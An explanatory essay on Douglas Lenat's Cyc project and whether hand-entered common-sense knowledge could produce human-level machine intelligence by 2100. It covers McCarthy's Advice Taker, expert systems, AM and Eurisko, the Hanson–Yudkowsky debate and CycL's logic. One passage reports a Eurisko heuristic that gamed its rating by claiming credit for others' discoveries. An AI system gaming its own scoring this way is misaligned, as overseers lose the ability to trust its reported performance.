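# Human-level machine intelligence by 2100, and whether hand-written common sense could produce it

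## What does it mean to say that written facts could give a machine human-level intelligence?

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its developers write down what almost everyone knows about the everyday world, one statement at a time, in a formal language that a computer can reason with. Lenat expected that a program with enough of these statements would be able to read, learn the rest of human knowledge from books and databases, and then do research. The systems that dominate AI in the 2020s are neural networks, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data rather than from facts entered by hand.

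### Terms

Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people, including drafting a contract, teaching fractions to a nine-year-old, and working out over the telephone why a boiler has stopped. Forecasters use narrower definitions. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom say a machine qualifies once it can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser turned their definition into a test. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. These definitions concern what a machine can do, however it was built, so they apply equally to a program full of hand-written facts and to a neural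 network.

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about objects, people, time and cause, and so rarely says, such as that a dropped cup falls. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples from the project: you have to be awake to eat, nobody remembers an event that hasn't happened yet, and half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half of a table is not a table.

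A knowledge base is a store of statements, called assertions, written in a formal language that a program can reason with. "Anna is asleep" is an assertion. "If X is asleep, X is not eating" is an assertion too, but it is also a rule, because it lets a program draw new conclusions from other assertions. Drawing such conclusions is called inference. From these two assertions, a program can infer that Anna is not eating, even though nobody entered that fact.

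The usual reason for storing facts in this form, rather than writing the right behaviour straight into the code, is that they can be reused. McCarthy used the example that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A line of code based on the fact usually serves only one of these purposes.

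### The Advice Taker

The plan to give a machine common sense by telling it things is much older than Cyc. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which a user would improve by making statements to it, while knowing little or nothing about how it worked inside. McCarthy had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 (the date given in a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). His definition of common sense was as much about inference as facts. A program has it if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and what people tell it.

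His worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Five assertions give locations: the man is at the desk, the desk is at home, the car is at home, and both the home and the airport are in the county. In the notation of the paper the first of these is at(I, desk). A rule makes "at" carry over from place to place:

at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

so that a car at home, in a county that contains the home, is also in the county. Another rule covers walking. If a place is walkable, and two things are both in it, then a man at one of them can walk to the other. The rule for driving is similar, with the added condition that he is at the car. Two more assertions make the home walkable and the county drivable, and one more rule puts a man who has gone somewhere at that place.

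The program would derive from these premises that the man can walk from his desk to the car, that he would then be at the car, that he can drive from there to the airport, and that doing both in order achieves what he wants. Its final conclusion is an instruction, do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deriving it starts the action.

McCarthy counted sixteen premises for this one trip. He required all of them, except the goal and the man's present location, to be things that any machine competent at finding its way around would already have in memory. Otherwise the programmer could supply the answer along with the question. The program would also have to pick the right sixteen from everything else in its memory, because McCarthy said that trying deductions on everything at once would take too long. He suggested filing statements under the kind of goal they serve and searching from specific goals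 to general ones, but admitted that he had no complete answer. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, replying at the symposium, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas".

### Expert systems and why they were brittle

The knowledge-based approach had its first real successes in the 1970s, and it achieved them by leaving out everyday knowledge. These successes were expert systems, programs intended to embody what a specialist knows about one domain. Dendral, which a Stanford group began in the 1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, reported how each layer of chemical knowledge narrowed the possible structures for one formula, C20H43N. The limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidates. Knowledge of valences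 cut that to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb about mass spectra cut it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry removed a further 200,000 or so, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data left one. For Lenat and Feigenbaum, the main lesson of the period was that the reasoning in such programs was simple and their power came from the knowledge.

MYCIN, the best known of the medical systems, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It consisted of rules, each pairing a pattern with an action. When the pattern matched a patient's data, the program carried out the action, and a chain of such steps led to a recommended course of antibiotics. McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who had to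 answer in the same format.

McCarthy nevertheless called such systems brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limits. If told that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death.

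The example that people in the field repeat most often involves a car. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper from Cycorp, the company that later took over the project, contains a dialogue between a user and a skin-disease program whose "patient" is a 1969 Chevrolet. The user answers that there are reddish-brown spots on the body, but no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum had described this only as something such a program might do, and it is best read as an illustration, not a record of a real session. The same is true of the loan program that approves an eighteen-year-old applicant with twenty years in the same job. Still, these failures are of the same kind as MYCIN's with cholera, which McCarthy described as a response that anyone could get from the actual system.

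A programmer could have prevented the measles diagnosis by taking a minute to add the assertion that inanimate objects do not get diseases. But the next user might enter a patient who died last year, or swap the figures for age and weight, and there is no obvious end to such patches. People cope because they can fall back on more and more general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit, who first tries general electronics and, when that doesn't help, turns the circuit off and on again or hits it.

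### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Someone has to put that general knowledge into a form the machine can use, which is slow and expensive. This problem, called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, already troubled the builders of narrow systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a program could become competent at many useful tasks with only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, but experts did not know those rules in explicit form. The builders had to repeatedly let the program make mistakes, ask the expert what was wrong, and add a rule. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the expert-systems period, Lenat estimated that perhaps twenty or thirty people in the world could do this work, and that demand was three or four times larger.

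Common sense is harder to collect in one respect, since it has no experts to interview and hardly any texts to copy from. In *CYC*, the project's founding paper, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described it as the knowledge that an encyclopedia's writers would assume readers already had. Their example, which came to them from McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither fact is in the text. To justify those two conclusions, Lenat and colleagues had to write out that people react to an event only if they are aware of it, that awareness requires being alive and either witnessing or hearing of the event, that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time, and that news of famous people spreads widely, especially to their rivals. The facts about fame and rivalry are needed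 because nobody would expect Wellington to know if Napoleon's barber had died instead.

They argued that one large knowledge base would ease both problems. Brittle programs could fall back on it. It would also make new knowledge faster to add, because a person entering a new concept could copy a similar one already there and change what differed.

McCarthy was less sure that anyone knew how to start. He never published his 1971 Turing Award lecture, and in 1986 he wrote a postscript in its place. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* stated that "no one knows how to make a general database of common sense" that any program could draw on. Such a database would have to cover what happens when a robot moves objects around, what a person can be expected to know about his own family, and how buying and selling work. McCarthy thought the main obstacle was the lack of a language general enough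 to express such things. Lenat, whose Cyc project was then two years old, disagreed about the method. He thought the builders would find out what the language needed by trying to write the knowledge down, and would extend it whenever something proved awkward to express. Argument alone could not settle which method would work.

### The claim in its strongest form

Lenat argued that a machine could not get its common sense by reading an encyclopedia, because reading already requires common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar does not determine which group is meant, and Lenat held that word statistics do not either. The reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. A program without that knowledge would misread the text it was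 supposed to learn from, so Lenat thought the only solution was to "prime the pump" by entering the first knowledge by hand.

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three steps. First, people write a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once this contains enough for the program to understand text, the program learns faster by reading and by absorbing databases. When it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it continues learning through experiment and discovery.

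The argument depends on how fast a program can gain knowledge by hand entry and by reading. Hand entry proceeds at a roughly constant rate, however much the program already holds. Learning from text starts near zero and speeds up as the program's knowledge grows, because new facts are easier to take in when they connect to old ones. The crossover point is the number of assertions a program must hold to learn by reading as fast as people can enter facts by hand. People should keep entering facts until the program reaches that point, then let it read. As of 1987, nobody had measured how fast a program with a large knowledge base could learn by reading. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, every program written up to then held so few assertions that its learning curve was almost flat.

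They expected the writing and the reading to take about a decade each, and to produce a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Human-level machine intelligence is a matter of what a machine can do, so such knowledge alone would not amount to it. They therefore relied on a further hypothesis, that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered reasoning mechanism and machines lack only knowledge. The full claim is that common sense is small enough to write down, that a program which has it can read, that reading supplies most of the rest, and that nothing else important is missing. The plan fails if any one of these is false.

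This was an unusual ambition for its time. According to Muehlhauser, the excitement over AI in the early 1980s was about commercially useful expert systems, and few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves saw a "moderate basis" for the three steps and only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could complete them on schedule. In 1995, Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative.

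### Two questions about 2100

The schedule in Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper was "this century", meaning by 2000. The year 2100 comes from general forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, which often extend to the end of the century. In 2016, for instance, Muehlhauser concluded that expert surveys and hardware trends were weak evidence that it would arrive in the twenty-first century. His conclusion assumed nothing about hand-written knowledge. Judging Cyc's approach by 2100 gives it a century longer than Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed, and neither they nor Muehlhauser predicted that it would succeed by then.

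Whether human-level machine intelligence will exist by 2100 is a separate question from whether written knowledge could produce it by then. If written knowledge does, the answer to both questions is yes. But a machine that learned everything from data would also meet the definition, without any hand-written assertions. So the probability that written knowledge produces human-level intelligence by 2100 cannot be higher than the probability that some method does, and it may be far lower.

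Surveys of researchers and the performance of trained systems are mostly evidence about whether machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2100. Whether hand-written common sense could produce it depends on different evidence, namely Cyc's record, how many assertions the job requires, and what a program could do once it had them. A disappointing result from Cyc hardly affects the chances that a neural network will reach human-level intelligence.

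Mixed systems are harder to classify. An example is a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that looks things up in a hand-written knowledge base. If such a system reached human level, it would count in favour of written knowledge only if it fell short of that level without the knowledge base.

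## Is it missing knowledge or missing design that holds machines back?

Lenat believed that machines lacked knowledge, and that nobody had to discover a new way of reasoning first. This belief came from two programs he wrote before Cyc, which both made discoveries for a while and then stopped. Why they stopped is open to dispute, and Lenat himself gave more than one explanation.

### AM and Eurisko

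AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Each concept was a record with up to 25 fields, such as its definition, examples and generalisations. AM kept a list of tasks, each with a priority that depended on the reasons for doing it. It took the top task and ran the heuristics whose conditions fitted. A heuristic could fill in a field, create a new concept or add a task to the list. One heuristic was that if some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, the things that are both should have their own concept. Another was to generalise any concept that had very few examples.

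AM started without numbers. It had a short program for testing whether two lists were equal, which compared their first items and then did the same with the rest. Removing the comparison of items leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is the beginning of counting. From there AM reached arithmetic and the divisors of a number. A heuristic about extreme cases then led it to numbers with unusually few divisors, which include the primes. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs, and when he recognised a concept he replaced its machine-made name with the usual one.

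Then AM stopped making discoveries. It went back to trivial arithmetic and finally reported that no task on its list had a priority above 200. Lenat roughly estimated that each discovery used about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a program with 250 heuristics could be expected to make about 250 discoveries. AM could not invent new heuristics. When Lenat added some by hand, it made a few more discoveries and stopped again.

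Eurisko, AM's successor, could invent heuristics. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he had expected. AM worked by making small changes to programs written in the language Lisp. Short Lisp functions correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to one often produced another worthwhile idea. Heuristics were long pieces of Lisp code, and a small change almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually produced another sensible heuristic.

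Eurisko worked on eight subjects, including number theory, chip design and fleet design for a war game called Traveller. In 1981 it won the game's US national tournament, using principles that, according to the journalist George Johnson, it "discovered itself", with some help from Lenat, who put his own share of the credit at 60%. Most competitors entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small weapons. Some of what it learned carried over between subjects. It had found that symmetry was desirable in chips, without understanding why, so it made its fleets symmetrical too.

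Lenat still had to check the results each morning and delete bad heuristics. One heuristic with almost the highest possible rating did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Letting Eurisko rewrite its own control program always led to bugs, which Lenat attributed to its poor grasp of programming and learning. Eurisko eventually stalled too, when its heuristics for making heuristics ran out as AM's heuristics had.

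### Why Lenat blamed missing knowledge

Lenat had earlier blamed these failures on design. In 1976 he pointed to AM's inability to produce new heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) argued that representation mattered most, because AM had benefited from a lucky fit between Lisp and mathematics that other subjects did not offer.

By 1987 Lenat had changed his mind. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (published in a longer version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991), he and Feigenbaum argued that the two programs probably had enough methods but had started with too few facts. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to spread. They concluded that a program needed a large part of everyday knowledge before it started, though they had expected the limit to be computing time and had hoped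 it would be the need for new representations.

Everyday knowledge leads to discovery through analogy. A doctor can plan an attack on an infection the way a general plans an encirclement, but only if the doctor knows something about both. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of what a program knows. AM's 115 starting concepts gave it about 13,000 pairs to consider, while a program with a million entries would have a trillion. Most of those pairs would be worthless, and Lenat and Feigenbaum relied on further knowledge to pick out the good ones.

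They turned this into general principles. The Knowledge Principle extends the lesson of Dendral, that power comes from specific knowledge, to difficult tasks in general. A program first needs enough knowledge to state the problem. After that, each addition helps more than the last until the program reaches the level of an ordinary practitioner. Further additions then help less and less, because they cover rare cases. The Breadth Hypothesis adds that unexpected situations often call for more general knowledge, as with the engineer's faulty circuit, or for an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. The Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis holds that intelligence is so poorly understood that researchers learn most by building programs that can surprise them. It recommends testing those programs on hard problems, because easy ones can be solved in too many ways.

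Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle "overwhelming" and the evidence for breadth "strong". The second claim is hard to accept. Their support for the Knowledge Principle came from expert systems, which worked in narrow fields. Their case for breadth was largely that programs without it got stuck, but nobody ever ran AM or Eurisko with a large store of everyday knowledge to see whether they would keep going. Other researchers could not try the experiment. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat had described AM too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and he never released the code of either program. The code was found in public archives only in 2023, the year he died.

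Infants are a problem for the theory, because they learn a great deal without anyone entering facts first. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that newborn brains are far from blank, since evolution has given infants a brain structure suited to learning about the world and senses that already pick out edges, shapes and motion. That is a reasonable answer, but it credits much of infants' learning to design, so their plan depends on written knowledge being able to replace what evolution built in.

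### The addition analogy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and its risks, took up this disagreement in 2008, as part of a longer debate about how quickly an AI might improve itself. Both found Eurisko impressive. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc ever since. He thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. Hanson replied in a post called "I Heart CYC". He argued that anyone who thought so highly of Eurisko should take seriously the lesson its inventor, Lenat, had drawn from it, that architecture is overrated and programs learn slowly because they know so little.

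Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier posts. His *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who can add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their calculators use a table of sums that experts typed in, for starting values from zero to one hundred, and give an error message for two hundred plus two hundred. Some engineers believe real addition will appear once the table covers the arithmetic everybody knows. Others want a machine that learns sums by observing apples, one that reads them on the Web, or a neural network that can be trained without anyone understanding it.

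A full table for the numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and one up to 1,000 has just over a million. A child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits, and how to carry, can add numbers of any length. So the engineers could extend their table forever without getting closer to a machine that adds. In Yudkowsky's terms, the calculators play back knowledge "generated from outside the system" and cannot produce it themselves. *Truly Part of You*, another post on his list, proposes testing whether one really knows something by asking whether one could work it out again after losing it.

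How well the analogy fits Cyc depends on whether common sense has anything like the rule for carrying in addition. Addition is the most favourable case Yudkowsky could have picked, because a short procedure generates every sum. No principle generates the number of wheels on a car or the place where Napoleon died. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already rejected the hope of finding a "Maxwell's Equations of Thought".

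Cyc was also more than a table, because it held general rules. Its writers would take a case such as a foundry, where the coke and ore must be worth less than the metal made from them, and generalise it to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs. The rule also covers bread and furniture. But people wrote it, and Yudkowsky complained that the machine could not have found it.

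*Artificial Addition* also criticises the use of logic for everyday reasoning, a subject Yudkowsky returned to in *The Nature of Logic*. His example is a burglar alarm. If it goes off, there was probably a burglar, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglar unlikely again. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, and researchers had invented dozens of special logics to get round this. Probability handles it directly. Suppose that on any night the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 10,000, the two are independent, and either one always sets off the alarm while nothing else does. Then the alarm makes the probability of a burglary

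0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001 − 0.0000001) ≈ 0.91

and news of the earthquake returns it to 0.001, because the earthquake already explains the noise. For Yudkowsky this was the kind of insight that no amount of extra assertions would replace.

Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of these points, and thought they did not refute the case for Cyc, because a program can have the right mathematics and still know too little. Yudkowsky still disagreed. He wrote that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to begin with.

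### Do the symbols mean anything to the machine?

The chimpanzee's signs raise an older objection. An assertion such as "the cat is on the mat" looks meaningful because the programmer chose English names. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that programmers replace those names with arbitrary tokens and see whether they still admired their system. The assertion then becomes "G1757 is in relation G1758 to G1759", which could just as well be about a dog under a sofa.

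One participant in the 2008 discussion answered with an idea from cryptography. The unicity distance of a cipher is the length of coded message beyond which only one sensible decoding remains, roughly the information in the key divided by the redundancy of the language. If the cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, the key holds about 88 bits and English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so about 28 letters are usually enough. On this view, a large knowledge base works like a long message. It contains more about the token G1757 than where it is sitting. A statement about the shape of its pupils rules out dogs. "Pupil" is also a token, but other statements specify that a pupil is part of an eye and that eyes respond to electromagnetic radiation. With enough linked statements, "cat" is the only meaning of G1757 that fits them all.

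The reply answers the charge that all the meaning comes from the names. Renaming every token would also leave the program's inferences unchanged. But the reply shows only that someone who already knew the world could, in principle, decode the whole store. A codebreaker already knows English, whereas a program that has only its assertions cannot compare them with actual cats. This may not matter for answering typed questions, because the user supplies the connection, but it matters for any task that involves recognising a cat.

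A weak set of assertions can also permit wrong inferences. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland examined how Cyc handled causes around 1990. It stored "X causes Y" as an if-then statement labelled "causal". In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. Suppose Freddie's fork has squashed a french fry. Then "if Dan's foot comes down on the french fry, the french fry squashes" is true, and since a descending foot can squash food, nothing prevents the statement from being labelled "causal". The program could then reason backwards from the squashed fry to Dan's foot as the cause. Copeland concluded that "causal" was only a tag. More assertions about causation might have narrowed its meaning, as the cryptographic reply suggests, but someone would have had to work them out.

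Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, had made a broader attack in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, his 1991 response to Lenat and Feigenbaum. Copeland quotes a passage saying that they proposed "to accomplish what others spend lives on" in a modest period of time. Smith thought they had gone from large intuitions to engineering without doing the conceptual work in between. He also held that a representation's meaning depends on its user's situation and dealings with the things it represents. "The shop shuts at six", for example, is informative only to someone in a particular town on a particular day.

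Lenat answered the charge of hasty philosophy by arguing that poor categories just make a knowledge base longer. He recalled a Japanese project that first divided everything into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. The only harm was that its builders had to write twice that trees need water, once for each group. This argument is convincing for trees but much less so for causation, where Copeland's example produces a false conclusion rather than just a duplicate entry.

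McCarthy thought the two sides were closer on context than Smith's tone suggested. In *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), a note to Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, he pointed out that Cyc had recently taken in more logic and that researchers in both traditions were working on ways to formalise context. A program can, for example, store the shop's closing time together with the place and date it applies to. Involvement with the world is harder to give a program. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to describe perception, movement and emotion in enough detail for the program to understand people who see, move and feel. That might be enough for giving advice over the telephone, but it would not let a machine look at the boiler.

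### Hanson's prediction

Hanson also made a testable prediction in 2008. Because Cyc's contents were more structured than English and easier to parse, he wrote, "AIs that can parse and use CYC should be feasible well before" ones that could do the same with random human writing. He added that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects ought to be importing Cyc's. One reader objected that no large independent project had done so. Another, taking Hanson's side, asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that ignored curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, then to scanned books and the open web.

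That is close to what happened. Language models trained on ordinary text could answer questions on most subjects by the early 2020s, and nobody had built anything comparable on Cyc. Hanson's sentence is true on a narrow reading, since Cyc's software was already drawing conclusions from its assertions when he wrote it, but he evidently meant machines that would use Cyc as a reader uses books. Stephen Wolfram, whose company sells software for computing with facts about the world, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but admitted in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he had never managed to use it. Cyc also did not go on to teach itself by reading. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) records that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came.

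The outcome is awkward for Yudkowsky too. In his parable he mocked both reading the Web and training neural networks that nobody understands, and he wrote that such clever ideas "never work". They worked without the missing insight he thought essential. Hanson and Lenat were right that a capable machine would need to take in an enormous amount of knowledge. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had put "if only our neural net were big enough" on their list of vain hopes. Lenat wrote facts by hand because he thought a machine without common sense could not learn from text, but language models learned from text without it.

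## How does Cyc represent a commonsense fact and reason with it?

Lenat's team wrote their facts in CycL, a formal language they developed in the late 1980s. Cyc had first stored facts in records divided into slots, like those of AM and Eurisko. Slots suit a fact such as the colour of a car, but Lenat found them awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one government believes another wants. CycL is a form of mathematical logic that can express both kinds of statement.

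### Constants, predicates and rules

The basic vocabulary of CycL consists of constants. A constant can name an individual (NeroTheCat), a kind of thing (Cat) or a relation (likesAsFriend). A relation that can be true or false of things is a predicate, and an assertion is a bracketed list with the predicate first and the things it relates after it. Two predicates do much of the work. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, a guide to the part of Cyc that Cycorp once gave away free, explains them with a cat:

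```
(isa NeroTheCat Cat)      Nero is a cat.
(genls Cat Animal)        All cats are animals.
```

"Isa" links a thing to a kind, and "genls" links a kind to a broader kind. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, give the rule that connects them:

```
(implies
  (and (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)
       (isa ?X ?TYPE1))
  (isa ?X ?TYPE2))
```

The question marks indicate variables. In English, the rule is that if X belongs to one kind, and everything of that kind also belongs to a second kind, then X belongs to the second. Cyc can therefore infer that Nero is an animal. If someone has entered that animals need to eat and sleep, it can also infer that Nero does. The two predicates are not interchangeable, because Cat is itself an instance of BiologicalSpecies, and a program that treated this "isa" as a "genls" would infer that Nero is a species.

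Other assertions limit what a predicate can apply to. The first argument of biologicalMother must be an animal, and the second must be a female animal. Cyc can therefore reject the statement that Julia gave birth to a prime number without a specific rule about numbers and childbirth.

To find facts worth entering, Cycorp's staff looked through ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. An ontologist (Cycorp's term for someone who writes assertions) would note that horses have heads and barns do not. They would then broaden the first fact to animals, and add that an animal has only one head, keeps it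 for life and does not share it.

Broadening saves a lot of writing. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about a hundred million assertions to state, pair by pair, that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are distinct (that a moose is not a mouse, for example). Cyc instead has one rule that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other. In the same way, Cyc can answer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, because she was a person and people normally have two.

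### Events

A programmer might store "John gave Mary a book" as a relation between three things, (gave John Mary Book1). This predicate has only three places, so it can't also record that the giving happened in August, or in the library, or that John was happy about it. Each addition would require a new predicate with more places, and rules written for the old one would not apply to it.

CycL therefore gives the event its own name and attaches each detail separately. In simplified form:

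```
(isa Giving1 GivingSomething)
(giver Giving1 John)
(recipient Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
```

A fifth assertion adds the month without changing the other four. The philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed this analysis of sentences about actions. Witbrock (2009), who worked at Cycorp's European branch, reported that Cyc had over 11,000 types of event and over 400 predicates for the roles in them. Because events share roles, one rule can cover many types of event. For example, the rule that whoever performs an action is alive at the time applies to giving, singing and cutting nails.

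Representing a real event takes some care. When Matuszek and colleagues entered Martin Luther's 1520 burning of a papal decree against him, they needed one event for the gathering, with its date, its place and at least forty students, and another for the fire. They also had to specify that the fire destroyed a copy of the decree, because Cyc could otherwise have inferred that the decree itself no longer existed, as if burning one copy of *Moby Dick* destroyed the novel.

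### Facts that are only usually true

Birds fly, but penguins do not. Links between kinds cannot have exceptions in CycL, so every penguin is a bird. The exception belongs in the rules about flying, which staff enter as true by default:

```
(genls Penguin Bird)
Default: if X is a bird, X can fly.
Default: if X is a penguin, X cannot fly.
```

If a user enters only that Pingu is a bird, Cyc infers that he can fly. If the user adds that he is a penguin, Cyc has one argument that he can fly and one that he cannot, and it prefers the argument based on the more specific rule. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Lenat and Marcus mention that teachers mostly sit at work, gym teachers do not, and a particular gym teacher might.

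Without the word "default", the two rules would contradict each other as soon as someone added a penguin to Cyc. As Copeland explains, any conclusion follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so Cyc could then prove false statements.

Cyc's builders at first gave every assertion a number for how certain it was. Nobody knew the true figures, and people in other projects had begun adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Lenat's team replaced most of the numbers with defaults and with comparisons, such as one assertion being less likely than another. This made the rules easier to maintain, but without numbers Cyc cannot calculate how quickly doubt builds up over a long argument. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were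 right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. This is a pessimistic case, because many steps in a real argument are matters of definition or arithmetic.

### Microtheories

"Ronald Reagan is president" was true of the United States in 1985, but not of France in 1985 or of the United States in 1995. Adding a date and a country to every assertion would make them all longer, and most depend on further conditions that nobody would think to list. Staff instead place an assertion in a microtheory, whose shared assumptions they state only once. With simplified names, and with "ist" meaning "is true in":

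```
(ist UnitedStates1985Mt (president RonaldReagan))
(ist France1985Mt (president FrancoisMitterrand))
```

These assertions do not conflict, because Cyc answers each question within a particular microtheory and the broader ones it inherits from. It can name several Jedi when it uses the Star Wars microtheory, but finds none when it uses the real-world one.

Moving an assertion between microtheories is harder. Lenat's example is the assertion that you can usually see people's noses, which assumes there is enough light. Anyone who copies it into a microtheory about total darkness must also copy that assumption. The assumption is false there, so the copied assertion does not contradict the microtheory's own assertion that nobody can see anything.

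Whoever writes an assertion must also choose which microtheory to put it in. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010) studied ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp licensed to researchers, and found that this choice could easily take several minutes, even for a trained ontologist who knew Cyc well. There were more than 20,000 microtheories by then, some of them 50 levels down. The hierarchy was also a poor guide, because every microtheory sat directly under the most general one, BaseKB, as well as under its real parents. The clothing microtheory, for example, was directly below both BaseKB and the artifacts microtheory. If an ontologist puts a fact too low, other microtheories never inherit it, and if they put it too high, Cyc applies it where it is false. At three minutes each, choosing microtheories for a million assertions would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

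### Napoleon and Wellington

Lenat's test sentences about Napoleon and Wellington make a full example. In a later version they read "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." A machine could connect the two with eight assertions, where p and q are any two people and e is any event:

1. famous(Napoleon)
2. famous(p) → bignews(death(p))
3. bignews(e), active(p) → hears-of(p, e)
4. active(Wellington)
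5. enemies(Wellington, Napoleon)
6. respects(Wellington, Napoleon)
7. Default: enemies(p, q), hears-of(p, death(q)) → not saddened(p, death(q))
8. Default: enemies(p, q), respects(p, q), hears-of(p, death(q)) → saddened(p, death(q))

The first four are adapted from *Napoleon and Wellington hearing of each others deaths* (1989), a note in which McCarthy worked out axioms for a database like Cyc. "Active" means active at the time of the event, here 1821. The other four are illustrations, not Cyc's own assertions. Lenat recalled that he and his colleagues covered about 150 feet of wall with notes and arrows when they first worked on the pair.

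The program infers from 1 and 2 that Napoleon's death was big news. With 3 and 4 added, it infers that Wellington heard of it. It then has two competing arguments. One uses 5 and 7 to conclude that Wellington was not saddened, because people do not usually mourn their enemies. The other uses 5, 6 and 8 to conclude that he was. Rule 8 has every condition of rule 7 and one more, so it is more specific and takes precedence. The program concludes that Napoleon's death saddened Wellington, which explains the second sentence. If a user asks why, the program answers with this chain of steps.

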